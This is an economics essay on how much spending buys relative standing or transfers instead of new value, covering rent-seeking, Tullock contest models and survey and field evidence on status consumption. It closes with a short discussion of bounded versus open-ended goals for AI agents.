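# How much economic activity is positional or zero-sum, and what that implies for the goals of AI agents

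## Relative standing, transfers and new value: the basic concepts

An activity is zero-sum when one party's gain is another party's loss, so the total stays the same, not counting the cost of the effort. Advertising can be zero-sum in this way. Suppose two shoe shops in one town together make $80,000 a year in profit before advertising costs, and customers divide between them in proportion to how much each advertises. Each shop spends $10,000, gets half the customers and keeps $30,000. One owner then doubles the budget, so that shop gets two-thirds of the customers and keeps about $33,300, while its rival keeps about $16,700. When the rival doubles its budget too, customers split evenly again, the town buys as many shoes as before, and each shop keeps $20,000.

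Both owners acted sensibly at every step, and together they are $20,000 a year worse off. The money went to a printer and a local newspaper, but the town lost the hours and paper used for the extra advertisements, which could have gone into something people wanted. Real advertising is seldom purely a contest for customers, since it also tells some buyers about shoes they would not have found.

Something similar can happen in household purchases, lawsuits, financial trading and lobbying, usually mixed with spending that creates new value. The positional share of a spending total is the fraction that buys relative standing or another party's income instead of new value.

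### Relative standing

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours' situation, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise between four and eight times in a century. Absolute needs might by then be satisfied, he thought, in the sense that people would prefer to give their energies to other things. Relative needs might not be, because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

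The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). The book distinguishes a material economy, where productivity can keep raising output, from a positional economy of things that are scarce in some absolute or social sense, or that crowding spoils. Hirsch never defined positional goods precisely, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his definition as scarce goods whose supply, at least for some time, can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality. Examples include Old Master paintings, suburban land, undiscovered holiday spots and leadership jobs.

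Growth cannot provide such goods to everyone, so Hirsch asked what happens when more people have the money to compete for them. Without barriers, the good gets crowded, as when a new suburb cuts an older one off from the countryside. Where owners can exclude people, the good goes to the richest bidders. With jobs, employers screen harder, and applicants need more education for posts that their parents got with less. Hirsch considered most of this competition wasteful, in different ways. A higher price for lakeside land only moves money from buyer to seller, but he saw waste in the leisure people give up to keep bidding. Schooling is a harder case because it also makes people more productive. Hirsch's son Donald Hirsch concluded 25 years later, in *Note Biografiche*, that education is neither a zero-sum game nor purely a positional good.

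Most economists now follow the American economist Robert Frank in defining a positional good more narrowly, as one whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. The two definitions classify a lakeside plot differently when the buyer loves the quiet lake and doesn't care about the neighbours' houses. The buyer must still outbid others for one of a fixed number of plots, so the plot is positional under Hirsch's definition but not under Frank's. Under the narrower definition, which applies from here on, the bidding is a zero-sum contest over an ordinary good. Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's concept explains more kinds of competition. Either definition works, as long as figures based on one are not compared with figures based on the other.

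Hirsch also expected families to spend a growing share of their income on positional goods as they got richer. The model in *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, gives no reason to assume this, even though it seems to follow from Keynes's distinction. Richer people may well value an extra unit of status more than an extra unit of ordinary consumption, but prices also change, and this can more than offset the effect on spending. Whether status-seeking grows with income is therefore an empirical question.

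### Transfers, the effort to win them, and lost rank

If a thief takes $500 from a house, the victim is $500 poorer, the thief is $500 richer, and the country's total wealth is unchanged. This is a transfer, and by itself it does not make society poorer. The thief's tools and planning do make it poorer, and so does the victim's new lock, because they use up time and materials that could have produced something. Hillman and Long (2017) stress in *Rent Seeking* that would-be thieves spend their effort before anyone knows which of them will succeed, so the loss to society comes before the theft, which only redistributes wealth.

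The American economist Gordon Tullock built a general argument on this in 1967, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. Arnold Harberger had put the loss from monopoly in the United States in 1929 at 0.07 percent of national product, which puzzled economists because it was far too little to justify their hostility to monopolies. Harberger's figure covered only the loss from purchases that high prices deter. It treated the extra money that remaining customers pay as a transfer, not a loss. Tullock replied that firms spend real resources to obtain and defend a monopoly, and that those resources should be counted as part of the loss. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) extended the point to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war, arguing that wherever a transfer is likely, some people will invest in getting it and others in preventing it. Anne Krueger's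 1974 study of import licences introduced the name "rent-seeking" for spending resources to capture existing income or a privilege instead of producing something new.

The private return on an activity is what it earns for the party that pays for it, and the social return is what it adds for everyone together. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives an example in which the two differ. A firm in a competitive industry makes almost no profit, but it could make $100 if its rivals vanished, and it can drive them out by spending $99. The private return is positive because the firm ends up $1 better off. The social return is negative because its customers end up $100 worse off, a net loss of $99 even before counting the loss to customers who stop buying. The social return can also be higher than the private return, as when an inventor collects only part of what an invention is worth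 to others.

Not all spending to gain or protect a transfer is a social cost. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, points out that a bribe is itself a transfer. Similarly, if a lobbyist takes a regulator to dinner, the value of the dinner to the regulator should be subtracted from the social cost. Bribes do harm indirectly, because they give people a reason to fight over the posts that attract them. Tollison also argues that not every lock is wasteful. Where there are burglars, a lock makes property more productive by protecting it, and it is wasteful only if there is a feasible way to do without it.

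A purchase can also lower other people's rank without taking any money from them. Ten people apply for one job, and one of them buys a $600 suit for the interview. As in any other purchase, the tailor earns money and the buyer gets a suit, but the other nine applicants now look slightly shabbier by comparison. If they all buy similar suits, the ten stand in the same order as before and have spent $6,000 between them. National accounts record the suits at full price and leave out the lost rank.

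How far any of this applies to ordinary business is disputed. Tullock and Krueger had mostly government favours in mind, and Tollison doubts that private competition generally produces the same waste. Children who dream of professional basketball get health and fun from practising, and siblings who compete for an inheritance look after their parents. These examples are good reasons to subtract side benefits before calling anything waste. Tollison also argues that rival firms would agree to drop wasteful advertising if antitrust law allowed it, so government is at the root of the problem. This argument is weaker because it concerns who is to blame for the spending, and the two shoe shops are still $20,000 poorer.

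### How much a contest uses up

In a contest, several parties spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, and the losers get no refund. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* counts elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying, sport and patent races among the examples. The mathematics is the same whether one contestant wins the whole prize or the contestants divide it, as the shops divided their customers.

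Tullock's standard model, from 1980, works like a lottery. There are *n* equal parties, the prize is worth *V* to each, and a unit of effort costs *c*. A party's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Write *x* for one party's effort and *Y* for everyone else's. The party expects to gain

V · x/(x + Y) − c · x

One more unit of effort raises the first term by V · Y/(x + Y)² and costs *c*, so the party adds effort until those two amounts are equal. Equal parties all choose the same *x*, which means that *Y* is (n − 1)x and total effort is nx. Putting these into the condition gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = c, and therefore

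x = (n − 1)V/(n²c)

Each of the *n* parties pays *c* per unit, so total spending is (n − 1)V/n. This total doesn't depend on *c*, so it stays the same when effort becomes cheaper.

With a prize of 100 and two contestants, each spends 25 and the total is 50. Each has an even chance of winning, so each spends 25 for an average return of 50. With ten contestants, each spends only 9, but the total is 90 and the average gain is just 1 each. Adding contestants reduces what each one spends but increases the total wasted.

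The two contestants would do better to agree to spend 10 apiece, which would give each an expected gain of 40 instead of 25. But each would then have an incentive to break the agreement, because raising spending to 22 against a rival who spends 10 lifts the chance of winning to 69 percent and the expected gain to about 47. The same formula fits the shoe shops. With $80,000 at stake and two shops, it gives spending of $20,000 each, the level at which they stopped.

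Dissipation is the fraction of the prize that the contestants' spending uses up. In the lottery model, it is (n − 1)/n for n contestants who value the prize at its face value (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022, *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*). Other assumptions change this fraction considerably. In an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner, ten bidders each spend $10,000 on a prize of $100,000, using up all of it. In the lottery model they would stop at $9,000, because each bidder notices that buying more tickets makes the tickets already bought worth less. If the highest spender wins outright, equal contestants use up the whole prize on average, even when there are only two.

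In *Efficiency and Equity*, Heijdra and Heijnen (2021) quote the general rule for two equal players. Dissipation is *R*/2, up to a maximum of 1, where *R* measures how sharply extra effort changes the odds. In the lottery, *R* is 1, so dissipation is one half.

Unequal contestants waste less than equal ones. If the prize is worth 100 to one party and 50 to the other, they spend about 22 and 11 in Hillman and Long's version of the lottery, a third of the larger value in total. Large groups that seek a shared benefit also spend less, since each member is tempted to leave the work to the rest. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that contests over several rounds never use up the full prize, although the maximum they can use up gets closer to it as the shortest route to victory gets longer.

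Spending can also exceed the prize. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that this can happen when contestants overrate what their own effort achieves, and it does happen in laboratory experiments. Outside the laboratory, however, lobbyists often spend very little on very valuable favours. Dickson and colleagues suggest that these findings may both arise because each extra dollar won matters less than the one before, so people fight hard for small prizes and comparatively little for large ones. The lottery formula is therefore a useful benchmark, but it can't replace records of what litigants or lobbyists spend.

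Heijdra and Heijnen model how this waste affects the wider economy. In their model, people divide their time between ordinary work and competing for a monopoly's profit. Time spent competing reduces output, which makes the country poorer, so the monopoly sells less and its profit shrinks too. Total income is highest when a few people are so good at winning the profit that nobody else tries. Those few then take all of it, so the least wasteful outcome is also very unequal.

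### Goals that end and goals that do not

Anyone who delegates work sets a goal, whether for a lawyer, an employee or an AI agent (a software system that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision). A bounded goal is satisfied by a definite result, after which more effort is worth nothing. Filing this year's tax return is bounded because more work on it achieves nothing once the tax office has accepted a correct return. No fixed result satisfies an open-ended goal, so more effort is always worth something. "Keep our shop ahead of the one across the street" is open-ended because the other shop can always respond.

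In the lottery model, one more unit of effort always improves a party's odds a little, however much it has already spent. The contestants stop at 25 only because the next unit would cost more than the improvement is worth. The person with the finished tax return, by contrast, would stop even if further work were free. Keynes's two classes of needs differ in much the same way.

Whether a goal is positional is separate from whether it is open-ended, meaning that no fixed result can satisfy it. A lawsuit over a boundary fence is zero-sum, but it ends with a final judgment. Making steel more cheaply creates new value, but a steelmaker would always have a use for making it more cheaply still. Measuring how much spending is positional therefore does not show how many goals are open-ended, and both affect what AI agents will be asked to do. The question is how much economic activity is positional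 or zero-sum, how much of the demand for AI agents comes from it, and how much of that demand would give agents open-ended goals.

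## Why most spending mixes both purposes, and how economists separate them

A single purchase usually creates new value and also serves a positional purpose, so an accountant could not sort invoices into the two categories. A family that buys a house on a good street gets shelter and a higher position than families who couldn't afford the street. A lawsuit over a broken ladder moves money from the manufacturer to the injured customer, but it also gives other ladder makers a reason to check their rungs. Evening tutoring teaches a child algebra and gives the child an advantage over other university applicants.

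The two purposes are even harder to separate in share trading. A trader who learns early that a company's sales are collapsing, and sells, gains at the buyer's expense. The sale also pushes the price towards the company's real worth, which helps everyone who relies on that price. Uneasy Money's *The Social Cost of Finance* (2013) quotes the economist John Cochrane on why the trader's profit is a poor guide to this benefit. The price moves while the trader is still selling, so the trader never collects the full value of the information, and there may be too little research as a result. But the first person to use the information gets all the reward, so traders also pay to be a few minutes ahead of each other, which Cochrane calls a waste. Profit therefore understates the benefit in one way and overstates it in another, and we can't tell from the trader's accounts which error is larger.

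### What the buyer gains and what others lose

The way round this is to split the gain instead of the purchase. Some of what a buyer gains did not exist before, and the rest comes out of other people's pockets:

buyer's gain = new value + what others lose

Suppose a furniture maker spends $100 on leaflets, which bring in extra sales with a margin of $150 after paying for wood, wages and delivery. Of that $150, $90 comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from another furniture maker. Economists call this part business stealing. The other $60 comes from people who would not have bought furniture at all.

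Of the furniture maker's $150 gain, $90 came from rivals, so the positional share is 90/150, or 60 percent. Subtracting the $100 cost from the $150 gain leaves a private return of $50. The social return excludes the $90, because rivals lost exactly that amount, so it is 60 − 100, a loss of $40. Adding the furniture maker's $50 net gain to its rivals' $90 loss gives the same answer.

A high positional share does not by itself make spending wasteful, since the cost matters too. If the gain is G, the cost C and the positional share s, the social return is

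(1 − s)G − C

If the leaflets had cost $20 instead of $100, the social return would have been +$40, with the same 60 percent taken from rivals. At a cost of $100, the leaflets do more good than harm only if the positional share is below a third.

This sum leaves out anyone who benefits without paying. The customers who switched, for example, may like their new tables better. Research is the clearest case, because a firm's discoveries take customers from its rivals, but other firms also learn from them. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) found that among American firms the gains from this learning outweigh the losses to rivals, and that the social return to research is at least twice the private return. The externality ratio combines these side effects into one number, the gain or loss to others per dollar earned by those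 who do the activity. It is −0.6 for the furniture maker and at least +1 for the firms in the research study.

### The first dollar and the last

The split also changes as spending grows. A dentist opens in a small town and spends $1,000 on a sign and a listing. These bring in $5,000 of margin, of which $500 comes from other dentists and the rest from people who had been putting up with toothache. A second $1,000, spent on larger advertisements, brings in another $1,000 of margin, of which $900 comes from other dentists.

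The positional share averages about 23 percent over the whole budget ($1,400 of $6,000), but the marginal share, on the second $1,000, is 90 percent. Banning the dentist from advertising would save $2,000 and lose $4,600 of new value, while halving the budget would save $1,000 and lose only $100 of new value. The average share is therefore the right measure for deciding whether an activity should exist, and the marginal share for deciding whether there should be a little less of it. Confusing the two can lead people to defend the last dollars spent because the average share is low, or to condemn the whole activity because the marginal share is high.

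The marginal figure is usually the worse of the two. A firm maximizing profit keeps spending until the last dollar brings back only a dollar. At that point G equals C and the formula above reduces to −s, so any positional share makes the last dollar a loss to society unless outsiders benefit from it. Kurlat (2019), in *The Social Value of Financial Expertise*, measured this in junk bond underwriting, where banks help risky companies sell their debt. The marginal social value of expertise there is 0.16 of its marginal private value, so when an underwriter earns an extra dollar by knowing more, society as a whole gains 16 cents. Kurlat concludes that further investment in expertise destroys value in this market, though the market may still be much better off for having some experts.

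### One party stopping, or all of them

Now suppose every furniture maker in the region sends out the same leaflets, and the effects simply add up. Each takes $90 from the others and loses $90 to them. Each is left with $60 of new margin for $100 of leaflets, so all of them are $40 worse off than if nobody had sent any. Yet a firm that stopped alone would save $100 and lose $150. The leaflets are therefore worth +$50 to a firm compared with stopping alone, and −$40 compared with everyone stopping. Both numbers are correct, so an estimate of the leaflets' value is hard to use without knowing which comparison it is based on.

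Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* made ice hockey the standard example. Professional players in the 1960s skated bareheaded, partly out of vanity and fear of ridicule, but also because many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. According to a Taipei Times (2005) column on Schelling's Nobel prize, players almost always favour a rule requiring everyone to wear one when they vote by secret ballot.

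Someone who pays $50 for a product shows that it is worth at least $50 to them, given what everybody else is doing. The payment doesn't show what others lose, or even whether the buyer is glad the product exists. People often object that this kind of analysis second-guesses buyers, since a product with many willing buyers must be making them better off. That objection is right only about what each buyer gains when everyone else's choices stay the same.

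Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. On average, users required $55 to give up their TikTok account for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and $47 to give up Instagram. When the choice was for all participating students at their university to leave together, the average user was instead willing to pay $24 to have everyone, themselves included, off TikTok and $6 to have everyone off Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay something for this.

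The two measures differ only in their baseline. Let u(1, X) be what a person gets from using the platform when a fraction X of others use it, and u(0, X) what a non-user gets. The usual measure of value is u(1, X) − u(0, X). The value of the platform's existence is u(1, X) − u(0, 0), where u(0, 0) is what a person gets when nobody uses the platform, which Bursztyn and colleagues set at zero. The second measure therefore exceeds the first by u(0, X), which is negative when being left out makes non-users worse off. On the TikTok averages, u(0, X) is minus $79 over four weeks. Because being left out is this bad, people will pay to stay on the platform even though they would also pay to abolish it.

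These amounts are uncertain, partly because only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. (Of the Instagram refusers, 39 percent would still prefer a world without it, against 57 percent of those who took part.) The joint deactivation was also hypothetical for most students, who put its chance of happening at about 45 percent in the Instagram study. But when Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps, people wanted them to exist, so the method doesn't automatically produce the opposite answer. The results do show that people can be willing to pay for a product that makes them worse off. They don't give a positional share for social media, because missing one's friends is not quite the same as being outranked by them.

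In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Robert Frank argues that many positional losses are large, tangible economic costs that fall on people who are badly placed to avoid them. He is answering another version of the reply, which holds that these losses are only envy and concern nobody but the envious. The nine job applicants whose old suits now look shabby are less likely to be hired, whether or not they envy anyone.

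### Asking people to choose

Economists can't observe the split directly, so they estimate it in four ways, starting with surveys. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to pick a society for an imagined grandchild. In one, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average was 360,000. In the others, the average was lower and the grandchild earned various other amounts. The more income a student would give up to put the grandchild above the average, the more rank matters to that student.

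The simplest version of the calculation assumes that a person's satisfaction is x − δm, where x is their own income and m is the average income. The marginal degree of positionality, δ, is the fraction of the gain from one more dollar that comes from moving up relative to others. If someone is indifferent between earning $2,500 where the average is $3,000 and earning $2,040 where the average is $2,000, they would give up $460 to lower the average by $1,000, so δ is 0.46.

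Suppose everyone in a town of N people compares themselves with the town average. One more dollar for one person raises that average by 1/N, so each resident loses δ/N. These losses add up to δ, which is therefore exactly what others lose per dollar.

The students' mean was 0.40 on this formula, and 0.45 on one that uses the ratio of own to average income. But few students were near the mean. On the ratio version, 44 percent came out below 0.1 and 31 percent above 1. Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some applied one rule throughout, either to save effort or because they liked to think of themselves as people who do, or don't, care about status. The choices had no real consequences for the students. They were asked to imagine a grandchild so that their own circumstances wouldn't affect their answers, but this may have led some to answer for people in general.

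Answers also depend on how the question is framed. About half the students chose the positional option for vacation time, compared with 20 percent of American students in an earlier survey that framed the choice differently. The ordering of the goods is easier to trust than the percentages. Cars and housing came out as more positional than vacations and insurance, and none of the four was purely positional or purely nonpositional.

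### Tracing the effect on neighbours and rivals

Instead of asking people, researchers can look for the harm that one party's spending does to another. This is hard because neighbours resemble each other and rivals face the same market, so their spending would move together even if neither affected the other. Researchers need something that changes one party's spending without directly changing the other's.

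Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2023), in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, used curfews on private cram schools to detect positional spending. South Korean provinces banned these schools from teaching after 10 or 11 p.m., starting in different years. Few children from poorer families attended that late, so the curfews mainly reduced spending by the rich, but poorer families then spent less too. The paper estimates that when the top 15 percent of earners cut tutoring by a tenth, tutoring falls from about 6 percent of poorer families' household spending to about 5.5 percent.

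The estimate is fragile. Provinces tended to change their curfews at similar times, and when Kim and colleagues controlled for other events in each year, the estimate for low-income families fell by about a quarter and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A deeper problem is that the estimate measures how families reacted, not whether they were harmed. Poorer families may have felt less pressure, or they may have treated richer families as a guide to what tutoring is worth, in which case the richer families' spending had not been harming them. The estimate would also miss any family that lost rank but did not respond.

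Studies of firms are more reliable, since lost sales appear in the accounts. Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate shifts in research spending unrelated to a firm's own prospects. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, added data up to 2015 and found spillovers of similar size. The bias in these studies comes from how researchers define a firm's rivals and neighbours, because they don't count harm or benefit to anyone else.

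### Modelling a joint retreat

Curfews show what happens when some people spend less. To estimate what would happen if everyone stopped competing, Kim and colleagues built a mathematical model of Korean families. In the model, parents' satisfaction depends on log(h − χH), where h is their child's human capital (skills and earning power), H is the average among the top 15 percent of children, and χ measures how much the comparison matters. They set χ at 0.078, mainly so that the simulated families would respond to richer families about as real ones had, and then set it to zero for all families at once.

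As a share of income, education spending per child fell 63 percent in the poorest fifth of families (from 13.6 to 5.0 percent) and 38 percent in the richest fifth (from 10.2 to 6.3 percent). The poorest families react most because the logarithm makes each extra bit of skill worth more to parents whose child is close to the floor, χH.

This is the counterfactual that the furniture makers needed, but its accuracy depends on the model's equation and the fragile spillover estimate. The model also overstates spending by the rich, at 10.2 percent of income per child against an actual 6.9 percent. Kim and colleagues got similar results from a second model, in which parents compete for a limited number of university places, and this gives the result some support.

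Some of the spending that disappears in the model is useful, since tutoring that parents buy for the sake of rank still teaches children something. When Kim and colleagues simulated a 20 percent tax on education spending, average human capital was about 5 percent lower in the long run and output per person about 10 percent lower, partly because people also worked less. A model of this kind measures how much spending the status motive drives, which is more than the amount wasted.

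### Classifying whole occupations

Surveys and curfews cover one kind of spending at a time. To cover a whole economy, economists usually assign each occupation or industry a single external effect, based on whatever studies exist. *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2015) did this for the United States in 2005, using eleven skilled professions and one category for everyone else. Teachers, for example, earned 3.2 percent of all income and, by the paper's estimate, raised other people's income by 7.3 percent of the total, an externality ratio of about +2.3.

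The drawback of this coverage is that everything a profession does gets the same ratio, so a lawyer who drafts a partnership agreement counts the same as one who drags out a divorce. Professions without a usable study get a ratio of zero, including medicine outside research, real estate and sales. Lockwood and colleagues justify the zero by arguing that people who suffer a harm can bargain with those who cause it until it disappears. That is plausible for two neighbours in a dispute over a noisy dog, but much less so for thousands of home buyers and their agents. These zeros pull the estimated total towards zero, whatever its true value.

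Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge the "inevitable subjectivity" of choosing between studies that disagree. They count managers as harmless in their main estimate, but if they had used a rival set of studies, they would have estimated that management costs everyone else 7.7 percent of national income, several times the harm they assign to finance and law combined.

Their ratios are also averages. Their figures for finance imply that each dollar earned there is worth about 67 cents to society, whereas Kurlat found 16 cents for the last dollar of expertise in junk bonds. Both could be right, because the first figure covers everything from financial advisers to securities traders, while Kurlat's covers a single decision in a single market.

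## Household spending on relative standing

When a family replaces its old car with a new one, it gets a more reliable car, and the other cars on the street look slightly older by comparison. The formula for income, x − δm, also works for a single good, where x is the household's spending on that good and m is the average household's. Each good then has its own δ, or marginal degree of positionality. Among the Costa Rican students whom Alpizar and colleagues surveyed, δ averaged 0.50 for cars, 0.51 for housing, 0.37 for insurance and 0.36 for vacation.

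Suppose each household on a street has $1,000 to spend on either a better car or a longer holiday, and values the two equally as long as nobody else changes what they buy. If every household buys the car, none gains standing over the others, so each loses the half of the car's value that came from comparison and keeps $500 worth of comfort and reliability. If every household takes the holiday, each keeps $640 worth, because less of the holiday's value comes from comparison. Each household would be $140 better off if they all chose the holiday. But no household has a reason to choose it on its own, since the two are worth the same to it whatever the neighbours do, and a household that likes the car even slightly better will buy the car.

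The $140 comes from the difference between the two values of δ. If holidays were as positional as cars, the street would gain nothing by switching, however much its residents cared about rank. Robert Frank's case for treating status spending as an economic loss therefore depends on some goods being more positional than others. As Alpizar and colleagues describe his argument, people spend too much on goods like houses, cars and jewellery and too little on goods like insurance and leisure, and higher taxes on the first group could make everyone better off. Economists usually consider such taxes distortionary.

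### What people say they would give up

Most surveys on this subject copy a design that Solnick and Hemenway used with American students in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). The students chose between a world in which they had more of something and a world in which they had less of it but more than other people. About 48 percent chose lower income with higher rank. They cared most about rank in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor, and least about rank in vacation time. Solnick and Hemenway asked only one question per good, so they could count positional answers but not estimate δ.

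Repeated questions solve that problem. In *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) had Swedish students make a series of choices for an imagined grandchild. In one pair, the grandchild earned either $2,500 a month where the average was $3,000, or $2,300 where the average was $2,000. Anyone who chose the second gave up $200 to lower the average by $1,000, so their δ is above 0.2. Most students cared about relative income, and most also cared about absolute income. In a model that adds up everyone's welfare, the results implied that an extra dollar for one person could lower the total, even at incomes far from extreme.

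Alpizar and colleagues applied the method to individual goods, which is harder because people decide how much to spend on a car. They solved this by having the grandchild's employer provide the car, house, insurance or vacation as a benefit of fixed value. The answers were mixed for all four goods, which contradicted the usual division of goods into positional and nonpositional.

Some of the answers behind their averages look odd. In the first pair of societies, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month in both, and only the average differed. Yet 22 percent chose the society where other people were richer, so they were either pleased for the others or ignoring the instruction to think only of the grandchild. In the last pair, 31 percent chose the second society, where the grandchild earned a third less and still only five-sixths of the average. The grandchild was closer to the average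 there in money terms (40,000 colones below it instead of 60,000), but a third of one's income is a lot to give up for that, which fits the suspicion that some students applied a single rule throughout. When Alpizar and colleagues dropped everyone who gave the same extreme answer for all four goods, the gap in δ between cars and vacation widened from 0.14 to 0.22 on the ratio version of the formula.

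Two larger and more recent surveys suggest that the general public cares less about rank than these students did. *Levels and Subjects* (Mageli 2021) surveyed 1,119 Americans and added a third choice in which everyone has the same amount. Forty-three percent chose rank for income, 25 percent for house size and for vacation, and 22 percent for apartment size. For houses, more people chose equality (38 percent) than rank. In surveys with only two options, people who prefer equality have to choose one of the others, which may have inflated the older figures.

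Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed 1,552 people in Germany in December 2022 and included a "no preference" option. The share choosing rank ranged from 33 percent for income to 16 percent for debt. The income question offered €3,000 a month where others got €2,000, or €4,000 where others got €6,000. People who chose the first gave up €1,000 to lower others' income by €4,000, which implies a δ above 0.25. In Costa Rica, 52 percent of the students had a δ above 0.25. Part of the difference comes from the extra option, and part may come from who answered, since Alpizar and colleagues found that students of economics, law and social sciences cared more about status than students of technology and natural sciences.

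The Costa Rican figures may also be higher because Mageli assigned half the respondents to choose for a grandchild instead of for themselves. That group was 6.5 percentage points more likely to choose rank for income and 5.7 points more likely for houses. The higher figures are not necessarily wrong, because people may hide their envy when they answer for themselves, as Mageli points out.

The answers might not measure concern for status, since a tired worker could pick the world with shorter hours without thinking about anyone else's. Behringer and colleagues checked this by asking people how often they compare themselves with others. People who did so more often were more likely to choose rank for every item except debt, and the link was strongest for income and a child's IQ. After controlling for satisfaction with income and free time, work ethic and environmental concern, the link held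 for all of these items except leisure. The answers therefore seem to reflect a real difference in how much people care about status, though not necessarily how much they would pay for it.

### What happens when the neighbours get richer

Field studies avoid hypothetical questions but have to work out why neighbours resemble each other. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer compared the happiness of Americans living in areas of about 100,000 people. To exclude the effects of local luck, Luttmer predicted each area's earnings from its residents' industries and occupations. Among 8,944 people in couples, interviewed between 1987 and 1994, those in higher-earning areas were less happy than those with the same income in lower-earning areas. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* lists a statistically significant coefficient of −0.21 on the logarithm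 of local earnings.

A second American study, *Where the streets have no name*, found no effect of local incomes on people's satisfaction, in either postal codes or larger areas. Asked whom they compare themselves with, respondents named family, friends, co-workers and people their own age much more often than people on their street or in their town. The two studies conflict on whether richer neighbours make people unhappy. But if people mostly compare themselves with family, friends and colleagues, a study of neighbourhoods could find no effect even when relative income matters a great deal.

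The Dutch Postcode Lottery gives a cleaner test because chance decides who gets richer. Each week, the lottery picks a postal code of about 19 households and gives cash and a new BMW to the ticket holders who live there. Typically, about a third of the households in a winning code each won about eight months' income, and the others got nothing. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2008), in *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, found that neighbours' winnings affected household spending on cars and on renovating the outside of the home. According to a 2010 version of the study, which the economist Chris Blattman quotes, a win by an immediate neighbour raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by close to 7 percentage points. The published version, *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (2011), found higher car consumption even among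 neighbours who had not entered the lottery, so their own prizes cannot explain it.

These are the kinds of spending that a status motive predicts, since everyone on the street can see a car or a new front door. Six months after a draw, the neighbours of winners were no less happy than other people. This is weak evidence that they lost nothing, because the winners were no happier either, after a prize worth eight months' income. A measure that doesn't detect a gain that large would probably not detect a neighbour's much smaller loss.

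*Conspicuous Consumption and Race* (Charles, Hurst and Roussanov, 2007) compared what Black, Hispanic and white American households spend on clothing, jewellery and cars, which strangers may judge them by. In survey data from 1986 to 2002, Black and Hispanic households spent up to 30 percent more on these goods than white households of comparable income, or about $2,300 more for a typical household, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Conspicuous Consumption and Race*. Before adjusting for long-run income, the groups spent about the same fraction of their resources on visible goods, according to a passage that Econlib quotes.

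Charles and colleagues argue that strangers infer a person's income from visible goods, so people gain more from displaying such goods when strangers expect them to have less money. This implies that a person's visible spending should fall as their own group gets richer, and the researchers found this pattern within each racial group. Differences in group income explained most of the racial gap in visible spending.

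This is compatible with the lottery result, where people spent more on visible goods when those around them got richer. People try to keep up with their neighbours, but strangers assume they are typical of their group, so people from a richer group make a better first impression and have less need to spend on visible goods. Positional spending can therefore rise or fall as incomes grow, depending on which effect is stronger. The $2,300 measures only the difference between groups and leaves out any status spending they have in common.

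People beyond a household's own street may also influence its spending. In *Habits and Envy* (2013), Drechsel-Grau and Schmid followed American households from 1999 to 2009 and found that their spending responded to changes in the spending of households they perceived as richer, as well as to their own past habits. Drechsel-Grau and Schmid attribute the response to envy, but they measured only spending, which could respond in the same way for other reasons.

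### Objections to Frank's argument

One such reason is learning. A neighbour's new car might show that a model is reliable or that a local dealer gives good credit, and a neighbour's new roof might lead someone to a good builder. Purchases like these would help the people next door instead of harming them. The lottery results do not separate learning from concern for status, because the things that are easiest to see from the street are also the easiest to learn from. They establish that people react to their neighbours' good fortune, but Frank's argument depends on the motive being status.

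A second objection is that imaginary choices are a poor guide to real ones. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank asks readers to choose permanently between two worlds. World A has a more productive economy, so a reader could afford a 10 percent larger house and 10 percent more restaurant meals there than in World B, but would rank lower. Standard economic theory treats World A as the only correct choice because it assumes that people care mainly about how much they consume in absolute terms. Frank thinks that choosing World B can be reasonable.

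Critics reply that people who face a similar choice in real life choose World A. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals* rejects the survey evidence and argues that people's actual choices show that they care about real income, not relative income. In *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, Friedman points to migration. People who move from a poor country to a rich one usually fall in rank but gain absolute wealth, and many more people seem to move in that direction than in the other. Friedman admits that this is an impression and that he has no data, though few people would dispute it.

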